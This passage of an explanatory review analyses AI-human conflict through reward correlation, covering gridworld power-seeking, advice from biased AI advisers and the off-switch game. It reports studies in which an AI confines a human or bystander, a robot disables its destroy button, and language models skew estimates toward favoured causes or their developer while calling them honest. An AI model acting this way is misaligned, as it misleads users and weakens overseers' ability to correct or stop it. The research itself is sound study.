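The new rule made short-sighted agents less opposed. Adjacent agents have fewer places to go, so both lose POWER, and both benefit from keeping their distance. The rule cut the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 in a state where the AI was in a corridor right beside the human, but only from 0.653 to 0.651 in one where the AI was at a junction farther away. A shared interest in avoiding something bad raises the correlation here, just as adding the ruinous fight to outcomes A to D did.

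For far-sighted agents, the rule had the opposite effect because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. The AI can trap the human in the corridor by standing at its mouth. The AI's POWER was highest in exactly those states where the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to trap them, and the human's POWER was low there. This is probably because the AI's rewards depend on both agents' positions, so confining the human gives the AI more control over which rewards are available.

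The AI's goals do not include trapping anyone. The behaviour also requires the AI to plan far ahead. As Harris and Suo increased the discount factor γ, they were surprised to see signs of the blocking option appear fairly abruptly above 0.9. This suggests that tests on short-sighted systems could miss a conflict that appears when the same system plans further ahead, although the evidence comes from a single maze.

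The AI doesn't necessarily use its option to block the corridor, because it would have to stay at the entrance and give up most of its own freedom to move. In a reply to a reader, Harris explained that the AI in this situation preferred to keep its own options open but still valued being able to confine the human.

In the maze, the far-sighted and short-sighted agents were equally opposed with the blocking rule (−0.45), and the far-sighted ones were less opposed without it (−0.32 against −0.54). These results don't support Harris's suggestion that competition might grow with the planning horizon because far-sighted agents all value the same few central positions.

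### How far does the result carry?

The human in these experiments can't adapt. It never learns that the AI has changed, and it can't ask the AI what it will do, move somewhere safer or make a deal. Harris and Suo see their setting as a model of the extreme case in which AI learns far faster than people, and accept that it may not describe the period before that. The AI's random movement during the human's training also matters, because in early tests a human that had trained alongside a predictable AI was more vulnerable later.

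The rewards are also unlike most real goals. They are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent from state to state, so two nearly identical situations can have very different values. Harris and Suo point out that real rewards are sparser, with a few outcomes mattering far more than the rest, and that they didn't test such rewards.

A negative ρ_P doesn't measure how much the human loses either, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the differences. In the maze with shared cells, moving the AI from the corridor to the junction lowered the short-sighted human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653, or about 4%.

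Harris and Suo didn't study negative values of ρ, and the coin-flip scheme can't produce them. Stavrianos's earlier *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* covers the extreme case, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total. It uses a different definition, in which a player's POWER is the best average reward it could get if the others kept to their current strategies. The players' POWER then adds up to at least that total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium.

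The zero-sum game with top, bottom, left and right, in which the rewards always add up to 3, illustrates this theorem. If the human always picks top and the AI always picks left, each player's best reply is worth 3. Their POWER adds up to 6 because each could exploit the other's mistake. If both randomise correctly, neither can get more than 1.5, and the total falls to 3. Between skilled opponents, total POWER is fixed, so one can gain it only if the other loses it. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to this work, proposed that POWER becomes scarcer as players' goals diverge, but left the relationship between the two extremes unresolved.

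No one seems to have published an independent replication of the gridworld results. One would be easy to attempt, because Gladstone AI released the code, POWERplay, with a function to reproduce every figure. Harris and Suo describe their findings as anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. They expect instrumental misalignment by default to be fairly robust, but say it would be good news if they were wrong.

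There are also doubts about the general thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises it with decision theory and concludes that it contains at least some truth but may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. A reader of Harris's post gave the example of a buyer who would pay up to $10,000 for a used car but makes a binding promise to pay no more than $5,000. The promise leaves the buyer with fewer options, but gets them a better deal if the seller would accept $5,000. Whether the buyer has gained or lost power depends on how one defines power, and Harris agreed that the value of such a commitment depends on the situation.

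*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether misaligned goals lead to catastrophe. In one of its examples, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. This agent has the wrong goal, but it would threaten humanity only if it also valued keys more than it valued people keeping control of their lives. An AI at ρ = 0 gives people's interests no weight, so this objection is about how likely such an AI is.

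### An assistant and a bystander

In the closest later experiment, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained an assistant to help one person, the user, on a 5 × 5 grid that also contained a bystander. The assistant's objective did not include the bystander's interests, much as when ρ = 0, except that here the assistant was serving someone else.

Yang and colleagues measured empowerment, which is how much information a person's next few actions carry about the state that follows. It is high if different actions lead to different places and zero if every action leads to the same place. They counted a bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, and others worked out the user's goal and helped with that. The table shows how often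 each type disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these figures are weaker evidence of conflict than they look. If any drop in empowerment counts, an assistant that helped and harmed the bystander equally often would score 50%, and several of the assistants scored less. The 96% is stronger evidence, because those assistants repeatedly froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal and that freezing it was an effective way to stop this. The assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the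 bystander, because they already treated it as moving at random in their calculations.

A more capable assistant was therefore not always worse for the bystander. When the assistant that maximised empowerment could move any box, it had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone, and the rate fell from 56% to 31%. Capability did the most harm when it gave the assistant direct control over the bystander and the objective made that control useful.

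The individual cases resemble the blocked corridor. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another didn't interfere with the bystander but left it trapped in a corner, because the user never needed to go there.

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new training raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The simulated people couldn't adapt to the assistant's behaviour, as in Harris and Suo's work.

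### Human power as the AI's goal

If unrelated goals cause competition for options, designers could make people's options the AI's goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that neither knows nor guesses what people currently want. It tries to keep them able to achieve a wide range of things they might want. A person's power in state s is

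W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)²,

where the sum covers every possible goal g, and V(s, g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more.

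The probabilities depend on how people behave, including their mistakes. If a person picks the intended item from a menu less reliably as the menu gets longer, adding items eventually reduces that person's power. Using the Boltzmann model of human error, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of items is about e^β − 1, or about six when β = 2.

To combine the power of several people, the AI adds up 2^(−W) for each of them and tries to keep the total low. This protects those with the least power. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 raises the total by 0.5, while a gain to any one other person who already has at least 1 bit lowers it by at most 0.5. The AI usually, but not always, chooses the action with the highest score ("soft" maximisation), because the formula may leave out something important about power.

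In a small gridworld, a locked door separated a human from their goal, a green square. The robot did not know this goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step out of the way. An AI with unrelated goals would have had no reason to do this.

Such a robot would open the door even when the human was happy to stay inside. Its reward could therefore have a low correlation with what the human wants at the moment, but it wouldn't compete for the human's options. In the maze, an AI with this objective would have reason to stay away from the mouth of the dead end. A low ρ is a reason for caution when an AI's goals are unknown, but it doesn't show whether the AI ignores people or is designed to serve whatever goals they turn out to have.

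The proposal also addresses the unpredictability that hurt the human in the one-step game. People can plan better if they know how an AI will respond, so the AI gains by making binding commitments, for example by labelling its buttons and always doing what each label describes. In the one-step game, if an AI with two moves announced its choice in advance, the human's average reward would rise from 0.62 to 0.67.

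An AI with this objective still has instrumental goals. If it makes people more powerful, it has reason to preserve itself, since people would lose its help if it were gone. A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), analyses a robot that can disable its own pause button and destroy button. In most versions of the model, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button. It may also disable the pause button if people rely on it heavily or are likely to press the button often. An AI that does research for people might gain more power than they do, because only the AI can understand some of the results. An AI with this objective might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would lead them to a worse outcome.

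Heitzig and Potham consider it unclear whether all of these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. That is less reassuring if the formula or the AI's model of the world is wrong. They warn of "wishful thinking", in which an AI forms a convenient but inaccurate picture of how people behave, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. An example with one robot and one door also provides very little evidence about how the approach would work among many people with conflicting plans.

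They also suggest a compromise with assistance games. The AI would start by giving every possible goal equal weight, then give more weight to goals that the person's behaviour made more likely. How quickly it updated these weights would determine whether it acted more like an assistant with a particular task or like a guardian of the person's options.

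## When can the human rely on what a partly aligned AI says?

Many AI systems affect people mainly by advising them. The human can usually believe an adviser with exactly the same goals, though in special cases even a fully aligned assistant does better by withholding something. If the goals are directly opposed, the human can't expect to gain by listening. Most advisers fall between these extremes, and small disagreements can make their advice less reliable than a high reward correlation would suggest.

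In game theory, cheap talk is a message that commits nobody to anything and whose sending doesn't itself reduce the sender's reward. The human can't check such a message, and the AI faces no penalty for sending a false one. The human therefore has reason to believe the message only if the AI would not gain by sending it when it was false.

### An adviser that always wants a little more

The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a human must decide what share of a budget to spend on a project. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the AI knows it. The human hears the AI's message and spends a share a. Their rewards are

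R_H = −(a − θ)²

R_A = −(a − θ − b)²

The human wants to spend exactly θ. The AI wants to spend θ + b, where b is its bias, a fixed positive number.

The AI can't credibly report θ itself. If the human believed its reports, the AI would gain by reporting θ + b. If the human subtracted b to correct for this, the AI would gain by reporting θ + 2b, and so on.

The human can still rely on rough messages. Suppose the AI says only which of several intervals θ lies in, and the human spends the midpoint of that interval. If the AI exaggerates by naming the next interval up, the human spends that interval's midpoint, which may be more than even the AI wants.

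At the boundary t between two intervals, the AI must be indifferent between the two messages. If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one ℓ′, the midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. The AI's favourite share, t + b, must be halfway between them:

t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. If the first of n intervals has length ℓ₁, the lengths add up to nℓ₁ + 2n(n − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ₁ has to be positive, n different messages are possible only if

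2n(n − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, the left side of the inequality is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the AI can send at most three. The three messages correspond to values of θ from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. Low messages are more precise because an AI that wants more spending has little reason to understate θ. Sending even two messages requires a bias below 0.25, so at 0.25 or above the AI can't tell the human anything useful.

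The next table adds the reward correlation, ρ = 1/√(1 + 120b²/7), calculated as if every combination of θ and a were equally likely. The typical error is the square root of the human's average squared error.

| Bias b | Correlation ρ | Most messages possible | Human's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.25 |
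| 0.25 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.29 |

At a correlation of 0.69, the human does no better by listening to the AI than by ignoring it and always spending half the budget. The correlation is high because the human and the AI agree that large mistakes, such as spending nothing on a project that needs the whole budget, are bad. But communication depends on the small range of choices near the best one, where they disagree.

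Vagueness lowers the AI's average reward as much as the human's, because the AI's is always the human's minus b². Both therefore prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. But they may end up in a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the human ignores the AI and the AI has no reason to say anything meaningful. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, argue that the most informative equilibrium is the natural prediction, partly because both sides prefer it, but acknowledge that nothing rules babbling out.

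### Getting more from a biased adviser

The human can sometimes do better by letting the AI decide within limits. In the budget game, the best rule of this kind lets the AI choose any share up to 1 − b, if the bias b is below one half (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). The average squared error is then b² − (4/3)b³, which is 0.0023 at a bias of 0.05, compared with 0.0159 for the best three-message equilibrium. Even at a bias of 0.25, where talk is useless, the rule halves the human's average squared error.

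This works only if the human keeps to the rule. Once the AI has chosen a share below the cap, the human can work out θ by subtracting b and will want to change the decision. An AI that expected such corrections would exaggerate. The human must also know the size and direction of the bias, which is much easier in a model than with a real AI.

A longer conversation helps a little. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Krishna and Morgan, the bias is 0.1 and the AI first says whether θ is above 0.2. If it says yes, a lottery gives it a 5/9 chance to add whether θ is above 0.4. If the AI loses the lottery, the human spends 0.6, which is far more than even the AI wants when θ is close to 0.2. This risk deters the AI from saying θ is above 0.2 when it is slightly below. The longer conversation lowers the average squared error from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

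An adviser's bias may depend on what the adviser has heard. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who advises headquarters on how much factory capacity to build, and who wants a larger division most when demand looks strong. Good news in a public demand forecast therefore makes the manager's advice less credible. In their main example, a fully accurate forecast would let the manager send five different messages after weak news but no useful ones after strong news. The best forecast for headquarters is deliberately less precise, and allows four messages after weak news and two after strong news. In their calculations, such forecasts reduce headquarters' losses by at most about 10%.

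Some advice is also credible because the adviser has no stake in that part of the decision. Suppose an AI earns the same commission whichever of two products a person buys, and nothing if they buy neither. The values to the buyer of each product and of buying nothing are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Only the AI knows the products' values, and only the buyer knows the value of buying nothing. The AI can't credibly say that both products are excellent, but it can credibly say which is better. Wolitzky credits this example to Chakraborty and Harbaugh. Honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and the buyer's average reward from 0.625 to about 0.72.

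### Talking when preferences are reversed

The budget game has one kind of disagreement. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) studied many kinds in *Communication and Common Interest* by generating random games. In each game, a sender sees which of three equally likely states the world is in and sends one of three signals, and a receiver then chooses one of three acts. Each player's reward for each act in each state is a random whole number from 0 to 99.

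Their measure of common interest, C, uses only rankings. In each state, it counts the pairs of acts that the sender and receiver rank in opposite order. There are three pairs, so C is 1 minus a third of the average count across states. C is 1 if the sender and receiver always rank the acts identically and 0 if their rankings are reversed in every state.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez searched 1,500 games at each of the ten possible values of C for Nash equilibria in which the receiver's acts carry some information about the state. This requires an informative signal and a receiver who uses it. The proportion of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. It stayed below 100% even at C = 1, because in some games the same act is best in every state, so information about the state is of no use.

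More surprisingly, a few games at C = 0 also had informative equilibria. Here is one that Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed, with the AI as sender. Each cell lists the human's reward first.

| Human's act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 4, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Act 2 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Act 3 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |

The AI sends "red" in state 1 and "blue" in state 3, and tosses a coin to choose between them in state 2. After red, the human chooses act 1. The state is then probably 1, where the human would prefer act 3, but there is a one-in-three chance that it is state 2, where act 3 is worth nothing. After blue, the human chooses act 2 two thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. Given these responses, the AI can't gain by changing its signals.

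The human's acts then carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) But this information doesn't raise either one's average payoff. The human gets 3.33 and the AI 3, the same as if the human ignored every signal and always chose act 1.

C = 0 is also a weaker condition than pure conflict. In state 1 of this game, act 1 is nearly the best for both sides, but rankings don't capture this shared interest. The Pearson correlation between the two sides' rewards across the nine cells is about −0.61. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also tried a stricter measure, which compares each reward with the average for that state, and found informative equilibria even when that measure was zero.

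They make no such claim for true zero-sum games. Neither side can gain from talk in those games, as in the game with top and bottom, because the human can ignore the messages and the AI can make them random. Wolitzky points out that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game therefore gives the players the same rewards as babbling, but that this need not be true when only their rankings are opposed.

An equilibrium may also be hard to reach. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) simulated populations of senders and receivers in which strategies that earned more than average became more common. They used 1,500 games at each of ten values of C and ran each game from 1,000 random starting points. Across those values, the share of simulations that ended with communication had a correlation of 0.999 with the share of games that had an informative equilibrium in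 the earlier study.

At C = 0, about 2% of the runs ended with some communication, but none was settling into an informative equilibrium. Most were cycling, with receivers learning to use the signals to the senders' disadvantage, senders changing what the signals meant, and receivers adapting again. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added random mutation to the strategies, no C = 0 run ended with communication. A human who found such an AI's messages informative today could be misled by the same messages later.

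### When the AI can commit to a rule

In cheap talk, the AI chooses its message after seeing the facts. In Bayesian persuasion, it instead commits in advance to a disclosure rule, which sets the probability of each message for each possible set of facts. The human knows the rule and responds to what each message implies about the facts.

If the AI could commit to a reporting rule in the budget game, it would choose to tell the whole truth, however large its bias b, because its average reward is the human's minus b² under any rule. But other games are less favourable to the human.

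Wolitzky gives an example that can be read as shopping advice. A person needs either the basic or the premium version of a product, with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. The AI earns 1 from a basic sale, 2 from a premium sale and 0 if the person buys nothing. The person gains 1/3 from buying the right version and loses 1 from buying the wrong one, so they will buy a version only if they are at least 75% sure it is right.

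| What the AI can do | AI's average | Human's average |
|---|---|---|
| Talk without commitment (AI's best equilibrium) | 1 | 0.11 |
| Always tell the truth | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Commit to its favourite rule | 1.67 | 0.11 |

If the AI can commit to a rule, it does best by recommending premium to everyone who needs it and to a third of those who need basic. A person who hears "premium" is then 75% sure they need it, which is just enough for them to buy it. If the AI can't commit and people always buy premium when it is recommended, the AI will always recommend it. In its best equilibrium, the AI recommends premium as often as it would under that rule, but people buy it only half the time when it does, so the AI has no reason to recommend it more often.

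The ability to commit therefore benefits the AI in this example and leaves the human no better off. The human would gain if someone else, such as a regulator or an employer, required the AI to tell the truth. The AI would also do better under that requirement than with no commitment.

Researchers disagree about whether to model a deployed AI's advice as commitment or as cheap talk. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats releasing a model with fixed weights as a commitment, because users can learn how it responds. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) prefers cheap talk, because a language model receives the facts before it responds and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. Each approach seems right in some settings. A company that can compare thousands of an AI's forecasts with what happened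 may learn its disclosure rule quite well. Someone who asks one medical question has no such record, and even a long record is of limited use if the AI behaves differently when its advice affects something it values more.

### Several biased advisers

Collina and colleagues ask whether competition among misaligned AIs could give a person the benefits of an aligned one. In their example, a doctor consults AIs made by rival drug companies. Each AI prefers better treatments but also favours its own company's drug. Because the AIs favour different drugs, an average of their goals may be close to the doctor's even if none of them is close individually.

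Their condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' reward functions comes within ε of the human's, after adding a constant c:

|Σ wᵢRᵢ(a, y) + c − R_H(a, y)| ≤ ε

This must hold for every action a and every state of the world y. The weights wᵢ must be nonnegative and add up to 1. Geometrically, the human's reward function must lie in or near the convex hull of the AIs' reward functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

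The condition can hold even when no single AI's reward is highly correlated with the human's. Suppose two AIs have rewards R_H + s and R_H − s, where s is a commercial interest that is uncorrelated with R_H and has three times its standard deviation. Each AI's reward has a correlation of only about 0.32 with the human's, but the average of the two rewards is exactly R_H, so ε is 0.

In one version of the model, each AI commits to a way of conversing, and the human then uses only the one that gives the best results. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium the human gets at least V − 2ε, where V is what a perfectly aligned AI would provide. The proof is short:

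1. Suppose the human gets less than V − 2ε.
2. Any of the AIs could switch to the perfectly aligned AI's way of conversing, and the human would then choose it.
3. In equilibrium, no AI gains by switching, so the weighted average of their rewards can't rise either.
4. That average stays within ε of the human's reward, apart from the constant, so the human could gain at most 2ε from the switch. But by step 1 the human would gain more than 2ε, which is a contradiction.

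The human needs to know which AI gives the best results on average, but not the weights or the AIs' goals. A person who can't evaluate advice loses the protection. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a human who consults all the AIs together, provided that one aligned AI could have taught the human the best action. The argument covers only one AI switching at a time, so it doesn't rule out collusion.

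The guarantee is also weak against a bias that all the AIs share. Suppose there are k drug companies, each with an AI that gets a bonus β when the doctor prescribes the company's drug, and the doctor can also prescribe nothing. With equal weights, the average of the AIs' rewards favours drugs over no drug by β/k. So ε is β/(2k), and the doctor loses at most β/k, which shrinks as more companies join. If every AI instead gets the bonus when the doctor prescribes any drug, the average bias stays at β however many companies there are.

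To test the condition, Collina and colleagues created 100 AI judges by rewording one prompt and compared them with a target set of judgements. For films, the target was average human ratings. For ethical scenarios, it was the same language model's scores under the original prompt, which makes that test less informative about people. The best weighted average had a squared error about 71% lower than the best single judge's for films and 52% lower for ethics. A simple average did worse than the best single judge for films. These tests show that a weighted average of reward functions can come close to the target, but not that companies would compete as the theory assumes.

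Several advisers are less helpful when none of them can commit. In theory, the human can threaten to take an action they all dislike whenever their reports differ, which gives each adviser a reason to tell the truth if the others do. This threat stops working if advisers sometimes make honest mistakes. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) requires equilibria to hold under uncertainty about such mistakes and finds that advisers in the budget game again reveal only intervals. The human does best by consulting advisers with small biases in opposite directions.

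When the human has more than one thing to decide, they can sometimes rely on biased advisers if the biases point in different directions. Suppose one AI wants more spending on roads, another wants more on schools, and neither is biased about the other's subject. The human can then ask the first about schools and the second about roads. Wolitzky credits the general version of this idea to Battaglini. It may fail when the two amounts have to fit within a single limit.

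### Advice that changes what the human wants

In all these models, a message changes what the human believes but not what the human values. An AI rewarded by approval may be able to change both. Suppose a person values outcomes A to D at 3, 2, 1 and 0 and rates the AI after seeing the result. The AI can produce A and get a rating of 3, or it can first persuade the person to value D at 4, then produce D and get a rating of 4. If persuasion reduces the AI's reward by less than 1, the AI does better by changing the person's values.

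The AI's reward correlates at +1 with what the person wants at the time of the rating, but at −0.2 with what the person wanted at the start. The reward correlation is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which version of the person R_H describes.

This can happen without the AI planning to manipulate anyone, because training on approval strengthens whatever behaviour came before high ratings. If some answers make users easier to please, training may strengthen those answers along with the helpful ones. Changed preferences are also harder to notice than false advice, because someone who has come to like D sees nothing wrong, while someone who spends too much on a project may discover the mistake later.

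Scoring the AI by the person's original preferences would remove this incentive but could create another problem. People change for good reasons, such as learning to enjoy exercise or realizing they have treated someone unfairly. An AI scored by the old preferences would have no reason to support such changes and might gain by preventing them. Designers could instead ask people in advance which kinds of influence they would accept. That seems better than either extreme, but the AI may be able to influence those answers too.

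### Language models with a conflict of interest

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models behave as the budget game predicts. They told each model the true state, its bias and how the rewards worked, and asked it to send a message. The study covered eight models and 39,569 messages. The next table gives the results for seven of the models under ordinary instructions. It omits Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the format rules. Information is on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full disclosure).

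| Bias | Most messages in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models sent precise messages, typically a number equal to the true state plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their own reward or to be honest made almost no difference. At a bias of 0.12, even someone who believed the inflated number would have an average squared error of about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium.

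This is weak evidence of honesty, because vagueness would not have helped the models. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from the messages how to correct for exaggeration, and the models had no chance to respond by exaggerating more. Some of the models could also work out, or perhaps remember, the strategic answer. When the instructions gave the number of intervals, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did.

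*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' own values affected their answers when the models had no stated payoff. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In half the cases the two causes are swapped. The threshold is the model's own median answer when no one mentions a bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on each side about half the time.

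Betley and colleagues measured bias as 2(p − 0.5), where p is the proportion of estimates that helped the good cause. The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so roughly 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. For GPT-5.6, the bias was 0.16 and the proportion was 58%.

The models differed in how openly they did this. Qwen3.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was aiming for the good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to be below 40 million spots to help the good cause. The model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million over several revisions, and repeatedly described the current figure as honest in its summarised reasoning. Most answers that users saw did not mention any bias.

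The user in this test probably prefers the good cause too, so the bias doesn't require opposed goals. A model can share a person's values and still give unreliable information if it gives some weight to the consequences of its answer when the person wants only accuracy. Part of the effect may come from a tendency to please the user, because Claude models were still biased, though less so, when the estimate decided only whether the user or the user's friend would choose the charity.

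Other tests checked whether models favored the companies that made them. Users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned that they were thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely said that it had affected the estimate.

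Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, and a low score could mean either that a model's values don't affect its answers or that it has no strong preference in that case. Many of the biases were small, and the bet is an artificial situation. The comparisons are still good evidence that values influence answers, because the prompts differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer.

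A conflict of interest can also come from the person an AI works for. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines business advice given when an executive's bonus is at stake. In one trial, projected operating income was $30,000 short of the target for the chief executive's bonus. The model's reasoning included this shortfall and a calculation that ending a research programme would save $75,000. The model then recommended ending the programme, giving execution risk, lost expertise and pressure on margins as its reasons. One trial can't show how common this is, and the stated reasons may have been sound. But a reader who saw only those reasons would not know that the model had considered the bonus.

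Users can sometimes protect themselves from biased recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's prompt removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, but this kind of protection doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products.

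## When does an AI have reason to let the human stop it?

A human who can't rely on an AI's advice may still be safe if they can switch the AI off. But the AI may have reason to prevent this, because a shutdown would interfere with almost any goal. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Whether the AI resists depends on ρ, what it knows about its own reward, and how well the human judges.

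### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering a single action, worth U to the human. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which gives the human U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives the human 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

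This is an assistance game, so the robot's reward is the human's reward, but only the human knows U, the reward from the robot's proposed action. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring gives the robot U or 0, whichever is larger. Deferring is never worse than acting directly or switching itself off, and it is strictly better on average if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

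*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. Asking is still slightly better, even though Rob is 90% sure that Alice will say yes.

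Asking Alice helps the robot because her answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If lightning hit the off switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it, so waiting to see whether it struck could never be better than acting or switching off, whichever was better.

An agent with a fixed goal has no such reason to wait. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that care what happens but not whether they have tampered with their shutdown button. By the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen without a shutdown, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after one.

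### Partly shared goals

In the off-switch game, the correlation ρ between the human's and the AI's rewards is 1. The following extension to other values of ρ is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the action is worth U_H to the human and U_A to the AI, where U_H and U_A are jointly normal, each with mean μ and variance 1, and have correlation ρ. The AI knows this distribution but neither value. The human knows U_H and allows the action if U_H is positive.

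The human allows the action with probability Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density, the height of the bell curve. For a given U_H, the AI's average payoff from the action is μ + ρ(U_H − μ). Averaging over the cases in which the human allows it gives

value of deferring to the AI = μΦ(μ) + ρφ(μ).

Acting at once is worth μ and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is at least as good as both only if

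ρ ≥ |μ|(1 − Φ(|μ|)) / φ(|μ|).

| Average value μ | Chance that the human would stop the action | Lowest ρ at which the AI defers | Human's average loss if the AI acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.84 | 0.01 |

At μ = 0, the AI has no preference between acting and switching off, so it defers if the human's judgement is even slightly informative about the AI's payoff. At μ = 2, the action is probably good for the AI and a veto would usually lower its payoff, so it defers only to a human whose goals are very close to its own. The correlation required for the AI to defer approaches 1 as μ grows. The same correlation is required at −μ, but there the AI's alternative to deferring is to switch itself off.

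The table assumes that the action has the same average value for both sides. Suppose instead that the action is always worth 2 more to the AI than to the human, with an average value of −1 for the human and 1 for the AI. The correlation is still 1, because adding a constant doesn't affect it. But the AI gets an average of 1 from acting and only 0.40 from deferring, so it acts. The human gets −1 on average, compared with 0.08 if the AI had deferred. The correlation ρ depends on how the action's possible values compare with one another, while the AI's decision to defer depends on how they compare with the value of a shutdown.

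To have reason to defer, the AI must also be uncertain about its own payoff. If it knows that the action is worth some positive amount u to it, deferring is worth u times the probability that the human says yes, which can't be more than u, however high the correlation. With μ = 0, ρ = 0.8 and u = 1, that probability is 91%, so asking lowers the AI's expected payoff by 0.09. At ρ = 1, the human is certain to say yes, so deferring and acting are worth the same.

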